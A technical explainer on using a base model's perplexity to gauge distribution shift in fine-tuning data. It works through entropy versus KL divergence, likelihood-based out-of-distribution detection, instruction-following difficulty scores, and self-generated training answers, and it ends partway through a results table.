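# Perplexity under a base model as a proxy for distribution shift in fine-tuning data, and its limits

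## What perplexity is and how it is computed for fine-tuning data

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It equals 1 when the model predicts every word with certainty, and it rises as the model predicts the text less well. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* lists it among the most common metrics for evaluating language models. Researchers evaluate models by comparing their perplexity on the same text. Developers preparing to fine-tune a model can also use perplexity to compare different texts under that model.

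Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the response more probable after the prompt. Some developers adjust every weight, while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, even if earlier training already taught it to follow instructions or reason.

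Safety training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, but it can damage abilities unrelated to safety. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal, a dataset of short, formulaic refusals. The model's average safety score rose from 38.3 to 99.5 percent, while its average accuracy on four benchmarks of science, mathematics and general reasoning fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Researchers call this unintended capability loss a safety tax when safety training causes it.

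*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) measures capability loss by taking the change in score on each unrelated task after training, dividing it by the score before training, and averaging over the tasks. The DirectRefusal run's average change was about −62 percent. The same training recipe with another safety dataset, STAR-1, left average accuracy at 40.7 percent and gave nearly the same safety score. Datasets with the same purpose can therefore differ widely in how much capability the model loses, and a developer would like to know before training which candidate examples will disturb the model most.

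### From token probabilities to a score

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on everything that comes before. To score an existing text, one looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next and takes its negative logarithm. That value is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for 0.5, 2.3 for 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01. Perplexity is the exponential of the average over the N tokens of the response:

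$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt, earlier tokens})\right)$$

Take the prompt "What is 8 + 9?" and the response "The answer is seventeen", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| answer | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| seventeen | 0.1 | 2.30 |

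The last column adds up to 3.32, its average is 0.83, and the exponential of 0.83 is about 2.30. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Most of the total comes from the last word. If the response ended in "17" instead, and the model gave that token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity would drop to 1.37, although both answers are correct and mean the same thing.

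(Anyone who checks the definition in the paper by Wu and colleagues will find a misprint. The minus sign stands outside the exponential and the logarithm is missing, which would make every perplexity negative. The values they report all lie above 1, as the standard formula requires.)

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt, so the logarithm of an example's perplexity is the training loss per token on that example before the first update. When the model already gives the right token a probability near 1, there is almost no loss left to reduce, so training on that token changes the model's predictions much less than training on an improbable one. This is why we would expect high-perplexity data to change a model more, though the change may or may not be harmful.

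### Scoring a training example

The developer first applies the chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Without it, the text would be in a form that the model's earlier training did not prepare it for, and the probabilities would partly reflect the odd formatting. The developer then feeds in the prompt and the response together. At each position, the model receives the actual preceding tokens rather than tokens it generated, and the software records the probability of the actual next token.

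Only the response tokens count towards the average. If the prompt counted too, the score would also depend on how predictable the user's wording is. In Hugging Face's code, tokens that serve purely as context get the label −100, which makes the loss function ignore them. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise scores 50,000 instruction examples on their response tokens alone. Even counting the marker that closes the response changes the score. In the four-token example, adding this marker with a probability of 0.95 lowers the perplexity from 2.30 to 1.96.

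The context used to compute perplexity matters more. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the base model write its own safety data. For harmful prompts, they prepend an instruction that describes the prompt as harmful and asks for a refusal, then train on the response paired with the original prompt alone. The response's perplexity can differ greatly with and without the instruction. Suppose a refusal is four tokens long, its last three tokens each have a probability of 0.8, and its first token has a probability of 0.9 with the instruction and 0.05 without it. The perplexity is then 1.21 with the instruction and 2.50 without it. The second score is the one to use for estimating how much training will disturb the model, because training leaves out the instruction, while the first reflects how the data was generated. The formula in Lee and colleagues' own analysis also conditions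 on the prompt alone.

In a response of 400 tokens, lowering the same opening word's probability from 0.9 to 0.05 raises the perplexity by less than 1 percent. This averaging makes responses with reasoning traces awkward to score. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and it is often much longer than the answer. If a trace of 400 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 0.3 and the answer that follows has 40 tokens with an average of 1.2, the trace alone has a perplexity of 1.35 and the answer alone 3.32. Together they have a perplexity of 1.46, which is close to the trace's and barely reflects the answer.

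A sensible rule is to score the tokens that the training loss covers. Xie and colleagues compute the loss on both the reasoning trace and the answer, so the score should include both. SafePath, a method that Lee and colleagues compare with their own, trains only on a short safety cue at the start of the reasoning, so perplexity over a whole SafePath response would mostly reflect tokens outside the loss. Reporting the trace and answer separately also helps, because a low combined perplexity can hide an answer to which the model assigns very low probability.

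Perplexity also depends on how much context precedes each scored token. Models accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so software has to split longer texts. Hugging Face scored a standard collection of encyclopedia text with GPT-2, which has a limit of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate chunks and 16.44 with overlapping windows that moved forward 512 tokens at a time, which gave most scored tokens more context. Most fine-tuning examples fit whole in a modern model's window, but a script that truncates or splits long reasoning traces will produce the same kind of error.

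### From examples to a dataset

Comparing datasets requires one perplexity figure for each, and there are several ways to compute it. For example, a dataset might contain two responses, one of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 16 and one of 300 tokens with a perplexity of 2. The mean of the two perplexities is 9. Averaging the negative log-probability over all 400 tokens and then taking the exponential gives 3.36, because the low-perplexity response supplies three quarters of the tokens. Hugging Face's code pools tokens in this second way, while Wu and colleagues report averages over answer sequences. Two papers could therefore correctly report very different figures for the same data.

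Outliers are a further difficulty. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they were about to fine-tune, reword the solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems. They then scored the results under the same model:

- the original human solutions had a mean perplexity of 2.45 and a variance of 0.81;
- the reworded ones had a mean of 2.11 and a variance of 9.28;
- solutions that the model wrote itself had a mean of 1.34 and a variance of 0.03.

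Rewording modestly lowers the mean perplexity, to 2.11, with a variance of 9.28, or a standard deviation of about 3. Because perplexity cannot be lower than 1, that much spread around such a low mean requires a few responses with very high scores. The typical reworded solution was therefore probably more predictable than the mean suggests. The median describes the typical example but ignores the extreme ones. Whether the mean or the median is preferable depends on the purpose, because the rare extreme examples may be the ones that do damage. Reporting the median with an upper percentile describes both the typical example and the extremes.

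It is also hard to tell whether a perplexity of, say, 2.1 is high without a reference range. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, provides such a range by sampling 16 responses from the base model and plotting the spread of their perplexities. Reasoning that the trained model had produced itself tended towards the low end of that range, while reasoning by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, typically scored much higher.

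### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Perplexity is averaged per token, so it is not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models both give the word "unhelpful" a probability of 0.1. One treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on the word is 10. The other splits it into "un", with a probability of 0.2, and "helpful", with a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is averaged over two tokens and comes to 3.16. Dividing the total negative log-probability by the number of characters instead removes this discrepancy, giving 0.37 bits per character for both models. Comparing models is still difficult because a stronger model predicts nearly all text better than a weaker one.

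Comparing datasets under one model avoids both problems. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, took answers from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B and had GPT-4 correct the mistakes with as few edits as possible. Each model gave lower perplexity to its own corrected answers. Under Mistral, the average was 2.47 for the Mistral answers and 3.51 for the Llama answers. Under Llama, it was 3.32 for the Mistral answers and 2.75 for the Llama answers. The ranking under each model is meaningful, but the gap between 2.47 and 2.75 is not, because those values come from different models. Since the ranking depends on the scoring model, that model should be the one the developer plans to fine-tune.

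### What makes the score attractive, and what it assumes

Scoring an example takes one forward pass, in which the model computes probabilities for all positions at once. It doesn't require generating text, updating weights or running a benchmark. Wu and colleagues recorded how long it took to prepare data for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Scoring the tokens of a few hundred programming solutions and choosing a cut-off took 5 minutes of GPU time, while having the model write its own solutions and filtering them for correctness took 12 hours. For the mathematics problems, the figures were 8 minutes and at least two days. Training on a dataset and testing the result measures its effect on the model directly, but adds a training run and an evaluation for every candidate dataset.

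Using perplexity to forecast capability loss assumes that perplexity measures distribution shift and that distribution shift predicts capability loss. Distribution shift here means the difference between the training responses and what the base model would write in response to the same prompts. The two assumptions need separate evidence, because even a perfect measure of shift would be useless for forecasting capability loss if shift did not cause any.

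Xie and colleagues conjecture that distribution shift is linked to capability loss, and then test this. Theory gives the conjecture only partial support. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's drift, meaning how far its outputs have moved from the base model's, limits how much its expected score on a task can change. But drift is a property of the model after training, and the proof does not show that a large drift is harmful. Lee and colleagues state explicitly that the distance between the training data and the base model does not by itself determine later performance.

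*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports that when a model with 7 billion parameters was trained further on chemistry text, it forgot earlier instruction examples more if their loss had been higher under the original pretrained model. This result shows which examples a model is likely to forget. It doesn't directly support using perplexity to choose new data, because a developer doing that wants to know which new examples will make the model forget other things.

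Perplexity may also be a poor measure of distribution shift for other reasons. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) objects that it ignores whether differently worded answers have the same meaning, like "17" and "seventeen" above. This objection is sound if the aim is to measure shift in content, but wording itself seems to matter for training. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers to algebra problems, and sorted the versions into a set with a perplexity of 2.10 under Mistral and another with 4.66. Mistral solved 30.3 percent of the test problems after training on the low-perplexity set, and 23.1 percent after training on the other. These figures don't show what the model lost outside algebra, but they suggest that a measure that ignores style would miss something. A deeper problem is that perplexity also depends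 on entropy, which is how varied the source of the responses is. Text from a more varied source can therefore have higher perplexity even if it is no further from the base model in KL divergence, the usual measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

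## Why perplexity differs from distance to the model

A short identity connects perplexity, entropy and KL divergence. Fix a prompt, and let q(y) be the probability that the source of the training data writes the response y. The source may be a person, a teacher model or the base model itself. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes the same response. The cross-entropy H(q, p) is the average of −log p(y) over the source's responses. Adding and subtracting log q(y) inside the average splits it in two:

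$$H(q,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log q(y)\big]}_{H(q)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

H(q) is the source's entropy, and KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence of the source from the base model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Both terms are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Perplexity depends only on their sum, so we can't tell from perplexity alone how much each term contributes.

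Expected log perplexity is an upper bound on the KL divergence, because it equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the text's source, which cannot be negative. Lee and colleagues state the same identity for safety data and call perplexity a "likelihood-based diagnostic". Under Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, their self-generated safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, against 7.35 for STAR-1. If those figures pool all tokens, the KL divergence is at most 0.44 nats per token for the self-generated data and 1.99 for STAR-1. STAR-1 could be closer to the model only if its source had an entropy above 1.56 nats per token, equivalent to a uniform choice among nearly five tokens at every step. That seems high for a teacher model's reasoning, so the ranking is probably right, but the size of the perplexity gap does not measure the difference in KL divergence.

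The identity holds for an average over all the whole responses the source might write. Reported perplexities instead average over tokens, usually from one response per prompt. Perplexity can be computed for a single response, but KL divergence is not defined for one because it depends on how often the source would have written other responses.

### Three worked examples

Suppose the base model generates text by sampling each token with the probability it assigns, and the text averages 1.2 nats per token. Its perplexity is e^1.2, or about 3.3, even though the KL divergence between the source and the base model is zero because they are the same distribution. A developer who rejected all text with a perplexity above 3 would discard much of what the model already generates.

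Training on samples from the model itself has no systematic effect at the start. Each update raises the sampled token's probability at the expense of the others, but the updates cancel on average because every token occurs as often as the model predicts. More generally, the source's entropy does not depend on the model's weights, so the gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of the KL term. This qualifies the earlier expectation that high-perplexity data change a model more. Improbable tokens cause large individual updates, but those updates add up only if the tokens occur more often than the model predicts.

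The cancellation needs many samples, though. If a developer trains for several epochs on a small file with one response per prompt, the model can start to memorise those responses, and the file itself becomes the effective target. That target has zero entropy because each prompt has one fixed response, so its whole cross-entropy is KL divergence. Ignoring the entropy term is therefore safer for a single pass over a large dataset than for repeated passes over a thousand examples.

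A dataset might repeat the same 20-token refusal after every harmful prompt. If the base model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.98, the total negative log-likelihood is 6.91 + 19 × 0.0202 = 7.29 nats. The average is 0.365 nats per token, and the perplexity is 1.44. Because the refusal never varies, its entropy is zero and all 7.29 nats are KL divergence. The base model would write this refusal about once in 1,470 attempts, yet its perplexity is less than half that of the free samples. The first token contributes 95 percent of the total, but averaging spreads that contribution over all 20 tokens. Real refusals plausibly follow this pattern, since a model that has begun to refuse can usually predict the rest.

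*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this averaging effect for the task of copying a string of bits. If a transformer of a common type copies some arbitrarily long string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, while the average negative log-probability of the right answer tends to zero as the strings get longer. An experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, compared strings of 0s with strings of 0s that end in a 1. As the strings grew, the two average scores converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The curves were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to stop early. These results concern correct copying rather than closeness in KL, but averaging over a long text can hide an unlikely opening in the same way that it hides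 a wrong bit.

The third example concerns self-generated data. Developers rarely sample a model at its plain probabilities. They set a temperature T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens. Suppose the base model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scoring each kind of sample under the original probabilities gives:

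| How the tokens were sampled | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 1.088 | 1.038 | 0.050 | 2.97 |
| Temperature 1 (ordinary) | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.091 | 1.98 |
| Always the likeliest token | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 1.67 |

Perplexity falls with each row of the table, while the KL divergence falls to zero and then rises. The text with the lowest perplexity is the furthest from the model. Text sampled at temperature 2 is closer to the model than text sampled at 0.5, although its perplexity is 50% higher. Self-generated data therefore have low perplexity partly because they come from the model and partly because developers sharpen them. Cutting off unlikely tokens before sampling, or keeping the most probable of several answers, also sharpens the data. Comparing the perplexity of sharpened self-generated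 answers with that of human answers will overstate how much closer the self-generated answers are to the model.

### Likelihood and unfamiliar data

The entropy term had already caused trouble in out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The obvious method is to fit a generative model to the training data and flag any input to which it gives a low likelihood, which for text means a high perplexity. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this method can fail badly. An image model called Glow, trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection, gave a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. The house numbers took 2.39 bits per colour value and the new CIFAR-10 pictures 3.46, which correspond to perplexities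 of about 5 and 11. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothing, handwritten digits took 1.83 bits and new pictures of clothing 2.96. Two other kinds of image model gave the same result. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with the identity above. Pictures of dogs and trucks vary more than house numbers do, so their higher entropy lowers their likelihood even under a perfect model. Unfamiliar data get a higher average likelihood than the training data whenever their entropy is lower by more than their KL divergence is higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, because entropy is hard to estimate for images, and they accept that poor model fit may be part of the cause. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection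 with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) provides some support, reporting that likelihood falls clearly as an image's estimated complexity rises.

A remedy is to compare two likelihoods. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second, "background" model on corrupted copies of the training data. Replacing 10 to 20 percent of the pixels or letters at random usually worked well, because it destroys specific patterns but keeps the general statistics. Dividing the main model's likelihood by the background model's cancels whatever both predict equally well. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance. With images of clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar, using the ratio instead of the plain likelihood raised AUROC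 from 0.091 to 0.996. On DNA fragments from known and newly discovered bacteria, the improvement was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. The plain likelihood of a fragment had depended heavily on its share of the bases G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the bacterium is new.

According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, the ratio works because the entropy of the incoming data appears in both average log-likelihoods and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference between two KL divergences, one from the data to the main model and one from the data to the background model, so the result also depends on the background model.

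The most probable output need not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood of new inputs resembles the likelihood of familiar ones. By this test, fine-tuning data with a perplexity far below the model's usual range also shows a sign of shift, as in the last row of the table. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test can miss shifted data, because a higher KL divergence and a lower entropy can offset each other and leave the likelihood looking normal.

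### Style and content in text

For text, the kind of difference that perplexity detects also matters. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates background shift, a change of domain or style, from semantic shift, a change in the features that determine the right label. The paper fine-tunes GPT-2 on one dataset, uses perplexity to detect unfamiliar examples, and compares this method with using the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data.

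Perplexity separated short film reviews from business reviews almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.575 for the classifier. It did much worse when the style stayed constant and the categories changed. With news stories from five categories as the familiar data and stories from 36 others as the unfamiliar data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.602 and the classifier 0.789. This suggests that perplexity will detect an unusual format or tone in fine-tuning data more reliably than a change in what the responses do.

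In the same experiments, a detectable shift did not always harm accuracy. The classifier trained on film reviews labelled 94.4 percent of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8 percent on film reviews. In another pair of datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity detected the shift about as well (0.946), but the classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 points. These figures measure a trained model's performance on new inputs, so they don't measure forgetting.

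Repetitive text that no ordinary writer would produce can have lower perplexity than real data. When the test examples had the phrase "and true is true" appended five times, GPT-2 gave them lower perplexity than the normal examples, which reversed the score and reduced the AUROC to 0.196.

Recent work on language models is more favourable to perplexity as a measure of familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checks it on OLMo, a family of models with public pre-training data, and finds that a statement's perplexity correlates highly with how often its word sequences occur in that data. This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than a developer needs, because a sentence can be common in the pre-training data and still be something the base model would hardly ever write in reply to a particular prompt, especially after later training has changed how it replies. Other papers assume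 the link. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025), for example, hypothesises that high perplexity indicates distribution shift, and so uses wrong labels in a prompt's examples as a stand-in for shift.

Low perplexity may not mean that text comes from a distribution close to the model. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting when a provider has altered a model, measured the perplexity of other models' text under GPT-2. The mean was about 24 for OpenAI's early model text-ada-001 and about 5.8 for the later gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The later model is probably not that much closer to GPT-2. Its prose is more likely just less varied, though the experiment does not separate entropy from KL divergence.

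### What else raises or lowers the score

Several ordinary features of a response move its perplexity without saying much about damage to other abilities:

- **Length.** A longer response dilutes each surprising token. Using the total instead of the average creates the opposite problem: *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that the probability of a whole sentence is highly sensitive to its length.
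- **Boilerplate.** Stock disclaimers and text copied from the prompt cost very little per token and pull the average down.
- **Rare names.** If a 30-token answer costs 0.2 nats per token apart from one surname that costs 9, its perplexity is 1.64. With a predictable name in the same place, it would be 1.22.
- **New facts.** The base model cannot predict a fact it has never seen, and teaching that fact may be the purpose of the training.
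- **Errors.** A wrong figure usually has a low probability, but a mistake that the base model itself tends to make has a high one.
- **Difficulty.** The correct next step in a hard proof may be improbable simply because the model cannot solve the problem.

Length and boilerplate distort the average. The other four can be real differences from what the base model would write, and when they are, they also add to the KL divergence. Every nat counts equally toward KL, whatever difference it comes from. Nine nats from an unfamiliar surname add as much as nine nats from skipping the reasoning before an answer, although the second would probably matter far more for a model's reasoning scores.

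Perplexity also depends on the scoring model's confidence. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9, any other token has a negative log-probability of at least 2.3 nats; if it gives that token 0.999, the minimum rises to 6.9. Veličković and colleagues analyse the same effect as a problem for choosing between models. By their formula for a two-way choice, a model that is right 80 percent of the time and always 95 percent confident has an average negative log-probability of 0.64. A model that is right 70 percent of the time and always 70 percent confident has a lower, and so better, average of 0.61, despite being less accurate.

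### When difficulty is the reason to keep an example

Developers who choose data to improve a model's instruction-following often want examples that the model finds hard. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced a widely used score for this, the instruction-following difficulty (IFD). It divides the answer's average negative log-probability after the instruction by the same quantity without the instruction:

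$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(a_i\mid Q,a_{<i})}{-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(a_i\mid a_{<i})}$$

Suppose the model's loss on an answer averages 1.5 nats per token without the instruction. If adding the instruction lowers the loss to 0.6, the score is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the instruction has removed most of the loss. If the loss falls only to 1.35, the score is 0.9. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the answer less predictable. Li and colleagues discard such pairs as mismatched and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

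"From Quantity to Quality" first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. It then used that model to score Alpaca, a set of 52,002 examples written by an OpenAI model, by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how hard an answer is to predict given its instruction, relative to how hard it is to predict alone. A fresh LLaMA-7B trained on the 5 percent of examples with the highest IFD beat the model trained on all of Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge. Human judges preferred its answers in 49 of 100 cases and the full-data model's in 26, with 25 ties. Selecting the examples with the lowest IFD produced the worst model of all the selection methods tested. Selecting those with the highest loss, and therefore the highest perplexity, also did clearly worse than training on everything. High IFD was therefore a better guide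 to useful data than high perplexity alone.

The highest-scoring examples mostly asked for stories, lists and explanations of concepts, while the lowest-scoring ones asked the model to rewrite, edit or classify a sentence. The instruction determines nearly every token of the answer when the task is to correct a sentence, but very few when it is to write a story. So the score partly measures how much the answer can vary, which makes "difficulty" a slightly misleading name for it.

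Training data can improve a model's answers in the eyes of judges and still leave it with a lower score on a test of something else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model trained on the selected 5 percent of Alpaca scored 36.5, against 41.7 for the model trained on all of it. With another dataset, WizardLM, the top 10 percent gave 33.1, against 37.8 for the full set. With Llama 2 13B, however, the selected 5 percent of Alpaca did slightly better than the full set (55.7 against 54.1). The comparison also lacks scores from before training, so we can't tell from it what either model forgot.

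Later papers do not always compute IFD the same way. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines it as a ratio of perplexities, PPL(y|x)/PPL(y), where the original divides average losses. Both versions put the same examples above 1, but they can rank the others differently. For example, an answer whose average loss falls from 0.4 nats per token to 0.2 with the instruction scores 0.50 by the original formula and 0.82 by the later one, while an answer whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 scores 0.60 and 0.45. An advantage of the later version is that its logarithm is the difference between two average negative log-probabilities of the same answer, so the source's entropy cancels on average, as it does in the likelihood ratio for images. The base model without the instruction serves as the background model.

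### Correcting the score

If the source is a model and its probabilities are available, one can estimate the KL divergence directly. For each training response, take the log-probability that the source gave it, subtract the log-probability under the base model, and average over M responses:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\log q(y_j\mid x_j)-\log p(y_j\mid x_j)\big]$$

The average needs a fair number of responses, because individual values can be negative. For the three tokens sampled at temperature 0.5, the values are 0.27, −0.43 and −1.53, and their average, weighted by how often each token occurs, is 0.091. The source's probabilities must include everything that shaped the data, such as the temperature and any extra instruction. If a filter kept only some of the responses, the calculation must account for the share it kept. When a quarter pass, each surviving response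 becomes four times as probable under the filtered source, which adds 1.39 nats. Two models with different tokenizers can still be compared approximately by summing each model's log-probabilities over the whole response before subtracting.

This method doesn't work for human writing or for teacher models whose providers return only text. A developer could instead train a second model on part of the source's data and use its probabilities for the rest. This requires an extra training run, and it underestimates the KL divergence by however much the second model differs from the source.

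A simpler correction compares each training response with the base model's own answers to the same prompt. *TuneShift-KD* (Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to find prompts that draw on what a fine-tuned model has learnt. It keeps a prompt if the fine-tuned model's answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the original model's answer has a perplexity of at least 1.5, both measured under the fine-tuned model. Pairing the answers helps to separate specialised knowledge from general difficulty, because both answers have high perplexity when a prompt is simply hard. To screen training data, one would instead measure the perplexity of the candidate response and the base model's own answers under the base model.

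The difference between the two averages equals the KL divergence plus the source's entropy minus the base model's. It therefore corrects for prompts that naturally allow varied answers, but not for a source that is more or less varied than the base model. For the fixed refusal, with free samples at 1.2 nats per token as the baseline, the difference is −0.84 nats per token. It is negative only because the refusal is less varied than the model's normal writing, so a large difference in either direction is worth investigating. The baseline answers must come from ordinary sampling at temperature 1, since sharpened sampling would make every other source look more distant.

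A variant that needs no generation takes less compute. The pass that scores a response also produces the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which can be used to compute the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, at each position. Subtracting this entropy from the actual token's negative log-probability gives a number that averages zero on the model's own free samples. This variant leaves the same difference in entropy uncorrected, and it requires the full set of probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

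None of these averages would reliably expose the refusal's first token, so it is also worth reporting the largest negative log-probability in each response, an upper percentile over all tokens, and the scores of the first few tokens separately. In the refusal, the largest value is 6.91 nats, on the first token. Reporting these values needs no computation beyond the original scoring, and Wu and colleagues use the same token scores to decide which tokens to leave out of the training loss. The model's own free samples also contain some improbable tokens, so they are needed as a baseline for the extremes. Somebody then has to read the flagged tokens, because a surname can have the same score as the start of a refusal.

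## Masking surprising tokens in code and mathematics training

If training on improbable tokens makes a model lose capabilities, leaving those tokens out of the training loss should prevent some of that damage. Wu and colleagues tested this on programming and mathematics data. Their experiment builds on two 2024 papers, one about having a model reword its training answers and one about why models learn so well from answers that other models wrote.

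### Rewording and familiarity

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, hypothesise that models forget because the training answers differ from what the models would write themselves. To reduce this difference, they give the base model each instruction with its original answer and have it write its own response, using the original as a guide. For mathematics problems, software compares the two final answers and keeps the original response if they differ. They then train the model to produce the reworded answer from the instruction alone.

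They fine-tuned Meta's conversational model Llama 2 7B Chat on OpenFunctions, a dataset that teaches models to call software tools. Training on the original answers raised its tool-use score from 19.6 to 34.8 percent, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 29.4 to 21.5 and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 13.4 to 9.8. With reworded answers, the three scores were 36.6, 29.1 and 15.2. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the two trained models differ by nine problems there. Rewording helped much less with MagiCoder, a programming dataset, where the original answers cut the tool-use score from 19.6 to 3.6 and the reworded ones cut it to 8.0.

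Yang and colleagues also varied the share of reworded answers. As the share rose, the trained model's replies stayed closer to the base model's and its benchmark scores improved, which links capability loss to drift. But all their measures compare the model before and after training, so they don't show whether perplexity would have predicted the loss beforehand.

Ren and colleagues measured perplexity before training and found that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B usually learned a task better from answers by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 than from human answers, which had higher perplexity. They argue that a model learns best from text that is already familiar to it. Their algebra results are evidence against the usual explanation, which is that model-written answers contain more detail. GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 327 tokens, and Mistral solved 30.2 percent of the test problems after training on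 them. When GPT-4 wrote out every step, the average rose to 452 tokens and Mistral's accuracy fell to 23.9 percent.

Training on familiar answers also seemed to preserve other abilities. Mistral solved 41.3 percent of GSM8K before training, 25.8 percent after training on 1,000 commonsense questions with human explanations, and 46.2 percent after training with GPT-4's explanations. Llama 2 13B started at 35.0 percent, fell to 13.2 percent with the human explanations and rose to 37.9 percent with GPT-4's. Llama showed no such advantage after algebra training, solving 36.0 percent of GSM8K when the training answers came from humans, 35.0 percent when they came from GPT-4 and 31.7 percent when they came from Claude.

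GPT-4 is also much stronger than the two models trained on its answers, so those answers may be better as well as more familiar. The paraphrasing experiment described earlier controls for this, but its results cover only the task the model trained on. Familiarity was also not always enough. Mistral scored 68.0 percent on the commonsense questions after training on human explanations, but only 58.6 percent after training on its own explanations that ended in the right choice. Ren and colleagues read these explanations and found that many had reached the right choice without sound reasoning.

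### Three sets of answers to the same problems

Wu and colleagues removed the stronger teacher from their main comparison by using data that each base model generated itself. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with LoRA. The training tasks were MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with 374 training examples, and MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. To measure forgetting, they tested each model trained on one task on the other, as well as on GSM8K, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, and BIRD, which requires writing database queries.

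The training answers came in three versions:

- **Human answers**, as supplied with each dataset.
- **Reworded answers**, made by Yang and colleagues' method, without the ones whose final result was wrong.
- **Self-generated answers.** The model wrote 32 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.7. Software discarded the incorrect ones and kept the one with the lowest perplexity.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with changes relative to the scores before training.

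| Training answers | Mean perplexity | Average change on other tasks | Change on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, human | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% |
| MBPP, reworded | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| MBPP, self-generated | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% |
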